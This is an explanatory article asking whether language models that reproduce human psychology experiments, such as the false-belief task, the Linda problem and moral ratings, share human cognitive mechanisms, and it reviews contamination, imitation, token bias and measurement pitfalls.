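# Do language models that reproduce human psychology experiments share human cognitive mechanisms?

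## Why the same answers need not come from the same process

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing a piece of text. For several years, psychologists and computer scientists have given these models the same experiments as people and compared the answers. In the false-belief task, for example, a participant reads a short story in which Anna puts a chocolate bar in a box and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves the bar to a drawer. The participant then has to say where Anna will look for the bar when she comes back. Adults nearly always say the box, and current language models usually give the same answer.

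Psychologists use this task to test for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. A person who answers "the box" has presumably worked out what Anna saw and what she therefore believes. A language model could do the same, or it could answer "the box" because its training text contains many versions of the story with that ending. PsyPost's *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* reports that models appear able to solve such tasks, but that their internal processes remain largely opaque. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) points out that high scores do not settle the matter, because the usual benchmarks do not test for a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The question of what produced the match arises whenever a model reproduces a result from human psychology.

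The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers need to predict what a model will do in untested situations, and Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that it would help greatly if they could use everyday notions such as belief and desire to do so. Human psychology could supply many more predictions, but its findings apply to models in new situations only to the extent that similar processes produce the behaviour in humans and models.

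### How a model comes by its answers

Developers start by training a base model, whose only task is to predict the next piece of text. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens from websites, books, forums and computer code. This procedure rewards the model for predicting what the writer wrote, with no separate reward for using the process that the writer used to produce it.

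The training text still reflects people's judgments. Suppose a story reads, "He promised to visit his mother in hospital and went to the pub instead. When his sister heard, she was". Writers continue with "furious" far more often than with "delighted", because people disapprove of broken promises and writers know it. A model that predicts the next word well has learned a regularity of human moral judgment, although nobody labelled the sentence as a moral judgment. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) distinguishes between using a language model as a model of cognition and using it as a model of the environment around people, with its cultural and ecological regularities. The training text also includes textbooks, articles and blog posts that reproduce classic psychology experiments along with their results.

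A base model may continue a question with another question, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. They train it on instructions paired with good replies, and on pairs of replies in which human raters have marked the better one. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces those that score well, such as correct solutions to a mathematics problem. Post-training shifts the target from what a writer would probably have written next to replies that raters prefer or that score well, so an assistant can stop making a typical human error that its base model reproduced.

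Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, such as the choices that participants made in experiments. Centaur, a 2025 model, was fine-tuned on choices from 160 experiments. A model fine-tuned this way is trained specifically to match human choices.

### Measuring a match

A behavioural match is agreement between a model's answers and people's answers on the same task. Researchers may measure it in different ways, such as comparing how often people and the model choose each option, or correlating their average ratings across many items. A cognitive mechanism is the set of internal states and steps that cause a person's or a model's answer. In the false-belief task, the reply "the box" is behaviour, while keeping a record of what Anna saw would be part of a mechanism.

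Where people make many choices in a row, researchers often use negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model assigns a probability to each option, and the score is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what the person actually did:

NLL = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Lower scores are better. With two options, guessing assigns each a probability of 0.5 and scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A model that assigns 0.8 to the option the person takes scores 0.22 for that choice. If the person takes the other option, to which the model assigned only 0.2, it scores 1.61, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model could score zero only by predicting every choice with certainty, and people are too inconsistent for that.

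Scores in real experiments can be close to those from guessing. In the two-step task, a player chooses one of two spaceships and then one of two aliens to look for treasure. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 0.61 for a standard cognitive model of this task. A model would get the same score by assigning a probability of 0.54 to every choice the player made, and guessing would assign 0.5.

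The formula is the same penalty used to train base models, with the person's choice in place of the next token. It uses only the probabilities a model assigns, so two models with the same probabilities get the same score, however they reach them. Da Pelo and colleagues therefore suggest that the measure may reward statistical prediction more than faithfulness to the mechanism.

A model's performance also depends on whether it sees a person's real choices. In a predictive test, the model receives the person's past choices and forecasts the next one. In a generative test, also called open-loop simulation, the model does the task itself and receives only its own past choices. For example, a person might choose a hundred times between two slot machines, gradually settle on the one that pays more, and repeat the previous choice 80 per cent of the time overall. A rule that always gives "same as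 last time" a probability of 0.8 has an average log loss of 0.50 in the predictive test, better than the 0.69 for guessing, although it ignores the payouts. When the rule plays alone, it starts with a random machine, switches about every five rounds, and never comes to favour the better one. Its forecasts favoured the better machine in the predictive test only because it was copying the choices of a person who had learned which machine paid more.

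### Input and output underdetermine process

The slot-machine rule illustrates an old problem, which is that more than one mechanism could produce any given finite record of questions and answers. The philosopher Ned Block took this to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That is one way to interpret the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which.

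Block imagines a machine that can carry on a sensible conversation about anything for an hour by looking up its replies. English has a finite number of words, so the list of conversations that could be typed in an hour is enormous but finite. A large and clever team picks out those in which one party's contributions are all sensible and records them on tape. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. Block judges that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

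The doctrine does not require an intelligent being to work as people do. Block describes Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave exactly like humans. Psychologists on both planets then discover that the underlying mechanisms differ greatly. Block says it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. He denies that the lookup machine is intelligent because it only relays answers that came from others. He compares it to a man named Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The Martians and the lookup machine both match human behaviour without sharing human mechanisms, but a psychologist would learn very different things about them.

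The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence between computer models and the mind. His *Computation and cognition* (1980) examines the view that computers and people both follow rules that act on symbolic representations. On that view, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a post in a University of Southampton discussion archive, explains that strong equivalence depends on the program, not the hardware, so a brain and a silicon chip could in principle be strongly equivalent.

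One program can find 7 × 8 by looking it up in a stored table, and another by adding up eight 7s. Both print 56, and they are weakly equivalent on every problem in the table. But the lookup takes as long for 7 × 2 as for 7 × 8, while the adding program needs more steps when the second number is larger. If a child also slows down as the second number grows, that is evidence that the child is adding. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* observes that choosing between such explanations requires indirect evidence about the states between input and output, and reports that Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the principal kind. The comparison also depends on which operations count as basic. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, calls the set of basic operations the architecture. Two programs can have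 the same flow diagram and still differ in what their elementary boxes do.

Flexible models make the difficulty worse. In *Not Even Wrong*, a commentary on Centaur, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that a theory of cognition rules out some results. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or long word lists to be remembered better than short ones. They argue that a language model fine-tuned on invented data with those patterns could reproduce them too. If a model would have matched people's behavior whatever it was, the match reveals little about why they behaved that way. This argument is weaker when a model matches people without having trained on data from the task in question.

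### The case for inferring process from behaviour

If underdetermination meant that behaviour could never be evidence of the process behind it, psychology would be impossible. Nobody can directly observe another person's mental processes, yet everyone attributes beliefs and plans to other people from what they do and say. In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) defend this kind of inference for machines too. They argue that behaviour justifies attributing a process to a system when that process best explains the behaviour. Their subject is consciousness, but they intend the principle to cover other hidden processes. Cognitive scientists used this kind of inference to identify the mechanisms of human thought, since the brain is about as opaque as a language model. In a supplement, Palminteri and Wu give the example of bumping into someone in a shopping mall. If they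 tell you to watch where you are going, you infer that they are aware of you, and if there is no reaction, you infer that you probably bumped into a mannequin.

They write the inference as Bayes' rule, with C for the hidden process and B for the behaviour:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B)

P(C) is the probability, before the test, that the process is present. Palminteri and Wu set it at 1 for consciousness in other people, which is why we need very little behaviour to be convinced of it. They set it very low for language models, because the models resemble people only in language, not physically. P(B) is the probability of the behaviour whether or not the process is present. Training on human text raises P(B) by making human-like answers likely even without the process, so those answers are weaker evidence of it.

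In an invented example, the probability that a model shares a human mechanism is 0.1 before testing. The model passes a famous test that it would pass 90% of the time with or without the mechanism, because the answer is all over the internet. The probability stays at 0.1. If the model then passes a new test that it would pass 90% of the time with the mechanism and 30% of the time without it, the probability rises to 0.25. Passing a second such test raises it to 0.5, and a third to 0.75, provided the tests are independent. If one textbook chapter could explain all three passes, the second and third add almost no evidence.

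So the inference is stronger when the tests are more varied and the results are less likely under rival explanations. Palminteri and Wu call for converging evidence and for tests designed to diagnose a particular process, and they dismiss rote repetition of training material as uninformative. They do not state the point about unlikely results, but it follows from their formula. They also do not use the argument to promote today's systems, which they consider very likely not conscious.

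They reply to Block that science deals with physical possibilities, and that his machine would need infinite memory and take forever to answer. Block's list is finite, but it would still be far too long to store. Someone who types 2,000 words in an hour from a vocabulary of 10,000 could produce 10 to the power of 8,000 different strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Even the sensible strings alone would be too many to store, so nothing that converses freely can be working from a complete list of replies. But a psychology experiment is much smaller than a free conversation. A reasoning test with a few dozen published items requires only a few dozen stored answers, which a model could feasibly remember.

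Better-designed tasks can reveal differences in process that a final score would hide. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion from it. Extended step-by-step reasoning greatly improved how the models used evidence and made their beliefs develop in a very human-like way, but it only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather.

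Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers who examine the inside of a model still need behavioural tests. Researchers now map internal patterns of activity onto categories such as belief and intention, but Friedman and Duede consider these methods too fragile to answer the question unless they are grounded in behaviour.

### Four explanations of a match

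A model may match human answers because its training data contained the test or an account of its results, which researchers call contamination. The model need not remember this material word for word. If it has learned from a text that most people prefer a sure gain to a gamble, it can give the typical answer to a gambling question that never appeared in its training data.

A model can imitate human text without having seen any record of the experiment. It continues the prompt as people writing about similar things tend to, and so reproduces the judgments in their writing, as in the story of the hospital visit.

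Different processes can reach similar solutions when the problem pushes any competent solver towards the same answers. Da Pelo and colleagues compare an aeroplane with a bird, which flies by a different mechanism. In the slot-machine game, anything that learns from payouts will drift towards the better machine, so different learning procedures can produce similar curves. Block's Martians could be another example.

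Anyone who claims that people and a model share a mechanism is claiming strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense, and has to specify the level at which it holds. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Pylyshyn's 1979 remark that a model under no restrictions is just a Turing machine (an abstract general-purpose computer), whereas a model under every possible restriction is a whole human being. A useful claim lies between these extremes, for example that people and a model both keep a running estimate of each slot machine's payout and correct it after every round by a fixed fraction of the difference between the actual and estimated payout.

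The four explanations lead to different expectations when an experimenter changes the task.

| Source of the match | After rewording | In a harder version | Without human choices or familiar text to lean on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered material | Match collapses, or the old answer returns although the question has changed | Success depends on whether the item was in the training data, hardly on its difficulty | Known results reappear; new experiments produce no reliable match |
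| Imitation of human text | Match survives ordinary paraphrase but shifts with phrasing that people would ignore | Match fades as the task moves away from what people write about | Single answers look plausible; long runs drift away from human behaviour |
| Similar solution | Match survives while the underlying problem stays the same | Both do worse where the problem is harder, but their errors differ | The model does the task competently, with a similar score and different habits |
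| Shared mechanism | Answers change where people's answers change, and hold where theirs hold | Errors and breaking points fall in the same places | The whole run resembles a person's, including the order of steps and the reaction to mistakes |

These are tendencies, and a single experiment rarely isolates one row. Rewording a task exposes remembered material well but does little to separate a similar solution from a shared mechanism, since neither should depend on the exact wording. To separate those two, experimenters need the pattern of errors and process measures, which are statistics of how someone did the task, such as the order of clicks. A model may also combine sources, for example by recalling the classic version of a puzzle and working out the variant, or by learning from human text a procedure that people actually use. People can also mix sources. A psychology student who has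 heard about Anna and her chocolate bar in a lecture may answer "the box" from memory, so a fair comparison has to check what the human participants had already seen.

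## Reasoning puzzles and cognitive biases, from GPT-3 to current models

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a puzzle about a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants decide whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

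Peter Wason's selection task, from 1968, uses four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break the rule. Most people pick the D, but many more of them add the 3 than the 7. Turning over the 3 is useless because the rule allows any letter behind it. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta et al., 2024) cites a study in which even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of such problems.

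The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of three problems that each suggest a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Contamination is a particular risk with puzzles this famous. Texts about them usually give both the common mistake and the solution, so a model that has memorized those texts could reproduce either one.

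### GPT-3 on the original tests

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022, later published in PNAS), Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve short scenarios from the psychological literature. They set its temperature to zero so that it always gave its most probable answer. GPT-3 solved six and made the mistake people usually make on the other six. It chose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem, priced the ball at 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, and gave the tempting wrong answer to the other two problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test.

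GPT-3 did better than most people on the selection task. Binz and Schulz used cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and the rule that a vowel has an even number behind it, and GPT-3 correctly chose the A and the 7 as the cards to turn over to test the rule. It also did well on a problem about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and the rest are green. A witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 0.41. People often ignore how rare blue cabs are, but GPT-3 answered 0.4.

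Getting twelve human-like answers out of twelve is less impressive than it sounds, because Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake. In the Linda problem, the only other option was that Linda belongs to the NRA, the American gun-rights organisation, so a random guess would have counted as human-like two times out of three.

Small changes to the wording then produced answers that few people would give. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose to turn over the A and the K. When they asked how likely it was that the cab in the accident was black, it answered 20%, although the city had only green and blue cabs. When they wrote that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. A hurried human reader might miss that slip too, but the order of the cards should make no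 difference to someone who has understood the rule. Even the original card prompt mistakenly described a number on one side and a coloured patch on the other, although two of the cards showed letters, and GPT-3 still gave the textbook solution. Binz and Schulz concluded that they could not tell from the scenarios whether the model was reasoning or repeating its training data.

They therefore turned to tasks that a program generates anew for each round. In one of these, a player sees four sample payouts from two slot machines, then makes either one or six choices between them. GPT-3 outscored people, losing an average of 2.72 points per choice compared with always playing the better machine, against 3.24 for people. People with six choices deliberately try the machine they know less about, because what they learn can help them later. GPT-3, however, showed no sign of this and tended to choose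 the machine it had already seen more often. Binz and Schulz think this habit comes partly from next-word prediction, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

GPT-3 differed more from people on a causal task. The prompt listed which of three substances, A, B and C, were in each of 20 wine casks. GPT-3 was told in one version that A causes both B and C, and in the other that B causes A, which causes C. It then had to estimate how many of 20 new casks would contain C if someone added B by hand. Adding B should not change the number of casks containing C in the first version, but should increase it in the second. People respond to this difference, but GPT-3 made the same predictions in both versions. Its predictions in the first version had looked correct, but Binz and Schulz judged that this was probably an accident.

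Some of the freshly generated tasks did produce human-like results. GPT-3 showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky found in choices between gambles, including a preference for guaranteed sums. In the two-step task with spaceships and aliens, it behaved as if it were planning with a model of where each ship usually goes. After a ship took a rare route and the player found treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to choose that ship again. People combine this kind of planning with repeating whatever was rewarded last time. GPT-3's similarity to people therefore varied from task to task, and contamination cannot explain all of it.

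### Errors that grew with model size and then vanished

Studying how human-like errors arise requires comparing successive models. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, compared ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, with 455 people. To limit contamination, they used 150 new problems modelled on the three CRT items. In one example from their preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs a dollar more than the camera. The tempting answer for the price of the camera is 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents.

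The researchers added 50 semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption hidden in them. The best-known example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. In a new item, the researchers asked which famous artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. If a model fell for an illusion, they checked separately that it knew the relevant fact.

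The smallest models mostly gave evasive or nonsensical answers. GPT-1 replied "a lot" when asked how many days it would take for a cave to be half full of bats. The tempting wrong answer became more common as the models grew, rising from less than 5% of CRT answers in the early models to 21% in a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and between 70% and 90% in the largest versions. It almost disappeared in later models.

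| | CRT: tempting wrong answer | CRT: correct | Illusions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 88% |
| People | 55% | 38% | 26% |

Psychologists often attribute the tempting answers to System 1, which is fast and automatic thinking, and the correct ones to the slower, more deliberate System 2. ChatGPT usually wrote out its working before answering, which might have served as its System 2. To test this, Hagendorff and colleagues first added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions for davinci-003. Its tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because much of the algebra was wrong. They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems, and ChatGPT-3.5's score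 did not change significantly. Written reasoning helped, but it accounts for little of the improvement.

Memorized answers cannot explain the rise in errors, since nobody had published the potato-and-camera problem. Part of the fall in errors, however, could come from memorized patterns. Putting 30 solved bat-and-ball problems before each question of that type raised davinci-003's accuracy from 0% to 78%. On the problems about machines and widgets, two examples raised it from 2% to 92%, because repeating the duration in the question is enough to solve them. Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training probably contained enough similar problems for it to learn such rules. They find this less plausible for the semantic illusions, which vary much more and which ChatGPT also learned to detect.

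Imitation of human text fits the rise well, since a model that predicts people's writing better will also predict their mistakes better. An imitator could still make the mistake more often than people do (80% against 55%) because the researchers ran the models at temperature zero. A model that gave the tempting answer a probability of 0.55 on every problem would then give that answer every time. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 was a version of davinci-003 fine-tuned for chat, so the two models were probably similar in size. This suggests that the fall came from post-training, which has a different target from predicting human text.

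Models could also make this mistake without having learned it from people, because subtracting one price from the other is the simplest thing to do with two numbers and the words "more than". On this account, a small model cannot follow the question, a larger one can follow it but takes the shortcut, and further training replaces the shortcut with the right calculation.

The fall in errors is hardest to reconcile with a stable mechanism shared with people. If davinci-003 had made the errors because it lacked time to deliberate, which is how the System 1 account explains human errors, ChatGPT-3.5 should also have made them when it had to answer immediately, but it mostly did not. People may also learn to spot the trick in CRT problems after seeing several, although psychologists dispute how large this effect is.

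Models also don't generally make the same mistakes as humans on reasoning tasks. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most incorrect answers on its tasks did not reflect any known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the largest share of human-like biased responses, at 21.7%. A 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 gave human-like responses, right or wrong, only 8.3% of the time.

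### Logic mixed with content

Lampinen and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a real similarity between people and models. They studied content effects, which occur when the subject matter of a logical problem affects how well someone reasons about it. For example, many people accept as valid the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays". Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays or are professors may not include any students. In a classic experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

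Content also affects how well people do on the selection task. If the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, far more people choose correctly. They check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

The researchers wrote new problems of three kinds, in versions that agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it or used invented words. For the selection task, they compared realistic rules with arbitrary ones. They tested nearly a thousand people and five main models, some base and some post-trained. On the easiest problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models nearly always answered correctly, and content made little difference. On syllogisms like the one about students, people and all the models did better when belief and logic agreed, and both were especially likely to accept a believable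 conclusion. Realistic rules also helped people and models on the selection task, though for two of the models the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

The agreement extended to individual problems, with models tending to fail the same syllogisms as people even among problems of the same type. Models were also less confident, as measured by the gap in probability between their two best answers, on problems that people took longer to answer. This relationship held for the easy problems and the syllogisms after the researchers accounted for the type of problem and whether the answer was correct. A system that had only memorized the general finding that people prefer believable conclusions would have no obvious reason to match people this closely. The effects also persisted when the researchers changed the instructions or added worked examples, and they were about as strong in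 base models as in assistants.

The selection task was the main exception. Most people performed no better than chance, while the larger models did better. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, or two cards on the same side of the rule, such as two letters. Models made both mistakes less often, but more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, like the F in Wason's version. A shared mechanism should have produced similar errors. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the models' errors depended partly on the scoring method, and were closer to human errors under a different one.

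The researchers offer two possible origins for the content effects. Models may copy faulty inferences from human-written text. Or people and models may both have adapted to a world in which most statements are believable, so that relying on content usually leads a person to a correct conclusion and a model to a correct prediction of the next word. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers suggest training models on altered data to see which features of the text produce the effects. They conclude that because a single network can show both biased and careful reasoning, psychologists who see both in people need not assume that people have a separate, symbolic reasoning system.

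### Changes that people would ignore

A model may also respond to details that have nothing to do with the content of a problem. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, say that a model has token bias if changes of wording that preserve the logic shift its answers in a predictable direction. They create pairs of problems, one original and one altered, and count the pairs in which the model solves only one of the two. If the wording is irrelevant, failures should be equally common on either side. Their test statistic is

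z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

where n₁₂ is the number of pairs in which the model solves only the original and n₂₁ the number in which it solves only the altered version. Suppose a model solves only the original in 40 pairs and only the altered version in 10. Then z is −30/√50, or about −4.2, which is very unlikely to be chance.

One of their tests is a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at a time. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when the researchers replaced the horses with other animals and, in some versions, changed the numbers. In another test, the researchers gave the Linda problem as an example before asking a new question of the same type. In the case they illustrate, GPT-4 answered the new question correctly after the original example, but incorrectly when Linda was renamed "Bob" in the example. They conclude that most of the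 models still struggled with logic and that much of the models' success on classic problems came from recognising familiar patterns.

Jiang and colleagues' standard for genuine reasoning is that irrelevant changes to a problem should have no effect, which people do not meet either. Some of their changes would probably affect people too. In one problem, a community leader named Kai is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. They compare the option that he works in law enforcement and belongs to cultural preservation groups with the option that he works in law enforcement and is learning the ukulele. The heritage option is more tempting because it fits the description, just as the feminist bank teller fits Linda, so a model that chooses it more often is behaving like a person. Changing Linda's name to Bob should not affect a person who had never heard of the puzzle, so if it affects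 a model, that is much better evidence that the model has learned the famous example.

Passing such a test does not settle the question either. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal trial in which ChatGPT still avoided the fallacy after Linda was renamed "Marta" and made two years older. ChatGPT could also explain the original puzzle accurately, which raised the question of whether it had reasoned or had imitated people who know the right answer.

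*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, argues that researchers can understand a model's strengths and weaknesses by considering what it was trained to do, which is predict the next word. A model should then do better with wording and tasks that were common in its training text. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier evidence that models reason more accurately about numbers that occur frequently. They do not take this as proof that models cannot reason, since people also reason better about familiar situations. They see abstract reasoning as a matter of degree in both. The likeness between models and people is then weakest where a model depends on the familiarity of a name or phrase and a person would not.

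### Belief questions and preference questions

Newer models solve most of the classic puzzles, so any human-like bias that remains is more interesting. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models sixteen questions from the psychological literature and collected 100 answers per question from each model. Ten questions concern beliefs, such as how to estimate a probability from evidence, and have a correct answer. The other six concern preferences, such as how much risk to accept. For these, the researchers count an answer as rational if it agrees with expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice.

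In one of the preference questions, you receive $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain $500. You then imagine receiving $2,000 and choosing between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Now most people gamble. But the two choices are the same, because the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. People choose differently because one question describes the outcomes as gains and the other describes them as losses.

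The table shows, for the most capable model in each of the four families, the number of questions on which most of its answers were of the stated kind.

| Model | Human-like, of 6 preference questions | Rational, of 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer models also gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, and the newer Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, and the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs, but they did not test either idea.

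The sixteen questions are famous, so contamination could have influenced both results. A forecasting task avoids this problem because the researchers generated the data. They gave each model a chart of 40 numbers and asked it to predict the next ones. The numbers followed the rule xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + ε, in which ρ determines how strongly each value depends on the previous one and ε is random noise. People usually forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, and so did the smaller models. The larger models were nearly accurate one step ahead but made the human error five steps ahead. People's forecasts also get worse at longer range.

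In another version of the forecasting task, the researchers told the large models what kind of rule produced the numbers. This made the models' short-range forecasts more biased, whereas the same information had made no difference to people in the original experiment.

Attempts to remove the biases suggest that the surrounding text strongly influenced the models' choices. Telling the models to think like a rational investor slightly increased rational answers. Bini and colleagues then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choices and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions they tested, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. Imitation would explain this well, because a description of how people choose makes the human choice a more likely continuation, even when the models are told to avoid it.

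All twelve models date from 2023 and 2024, so the 2026 paper describes an earlier generation than the one now in use. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* found a similarly uneven pattern when it tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models beat a human control group on a version of the selection task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. On questions about how common certain kinds of words are, they often showed the availability bias, the tendency to judge something common because examples come to mind easily. The language of the prompt affected results on every task, although the logic of the selection task is the same in Russian and English.

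Current models often produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and older results suggest that this would make some of their answers less human-like. Lampinen and colleagues found that written reasoning could weaken content effects in large models, especially when the prompt demonstrated the kind of reasoning required. In experiments by Bini and colleagues, models gave rational answers to preference questions far more often when they reported having reasoned analytically. However, a model's report about its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Neither result shows whether longer reasoning would remove the human pattern in preferences too, or only in problems with a correct solution.

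## Moral judgments that match on average and diverge when the wording changes

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers usually compare a model's moral judgments with the average judgments of people. The best-known comparison, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), used 464 short scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios described acts such as shouting at a server, taking someone else's parking space, or saving somebody from an oncoming car, and people had already rated how moral or immoral each act was. The researchers had davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, rate the same acts on a scale from −4 to 4.

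The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. In the one dataset broken down by gender and age, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for every group. An earlier language model had reached 0.79 on the cruder task of sorting acts into immoral and not immoral.

*How are those AI participants doing anyway?* describes a prompt containing an instruction, four rated examples and the new scenario. The researchers drew the examples at random from a set of sixteen that they kept out of the test. They also checked whether the model could complete fragments of the test material from memory, and concluded that it had not simply memorized the scenarios. The model could still have been imitating the many judgments about rudeness, theft and rescue in human text.

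Dillion and colleagues called their result an anecdote. They suggested that moral judgments might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that a model can detect in the text, such as whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where moral considerations conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

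### What a correlation over a wide range can hide

The usual correlation coefficient for human ratings x and model ratings y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Acts rated far from the average contribute most to the sums. If half the acts are clearly good and half clearly bad, a model can therefore score very highly just by telling the two halves apart. The ratings in this table are invented.

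| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls a drowning child out of a river | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Gives a coat to a stranger in the cold | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Carries a neighbour's shopping | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Yells at a waiter | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| Steals a bicycle | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Murders a man for his wallet | −3.8 | −2.6 |

Both columns average zero. The products of the paired ratings add up to 60 and the squares in each column add up to 62.88, so r is 60/62.88, or 0.95. But the model rates murder as less serious than yelling at a waiter, and it also ranks the good acts in reverse order. The correlation is −1 within the good acts and within the bad acts.

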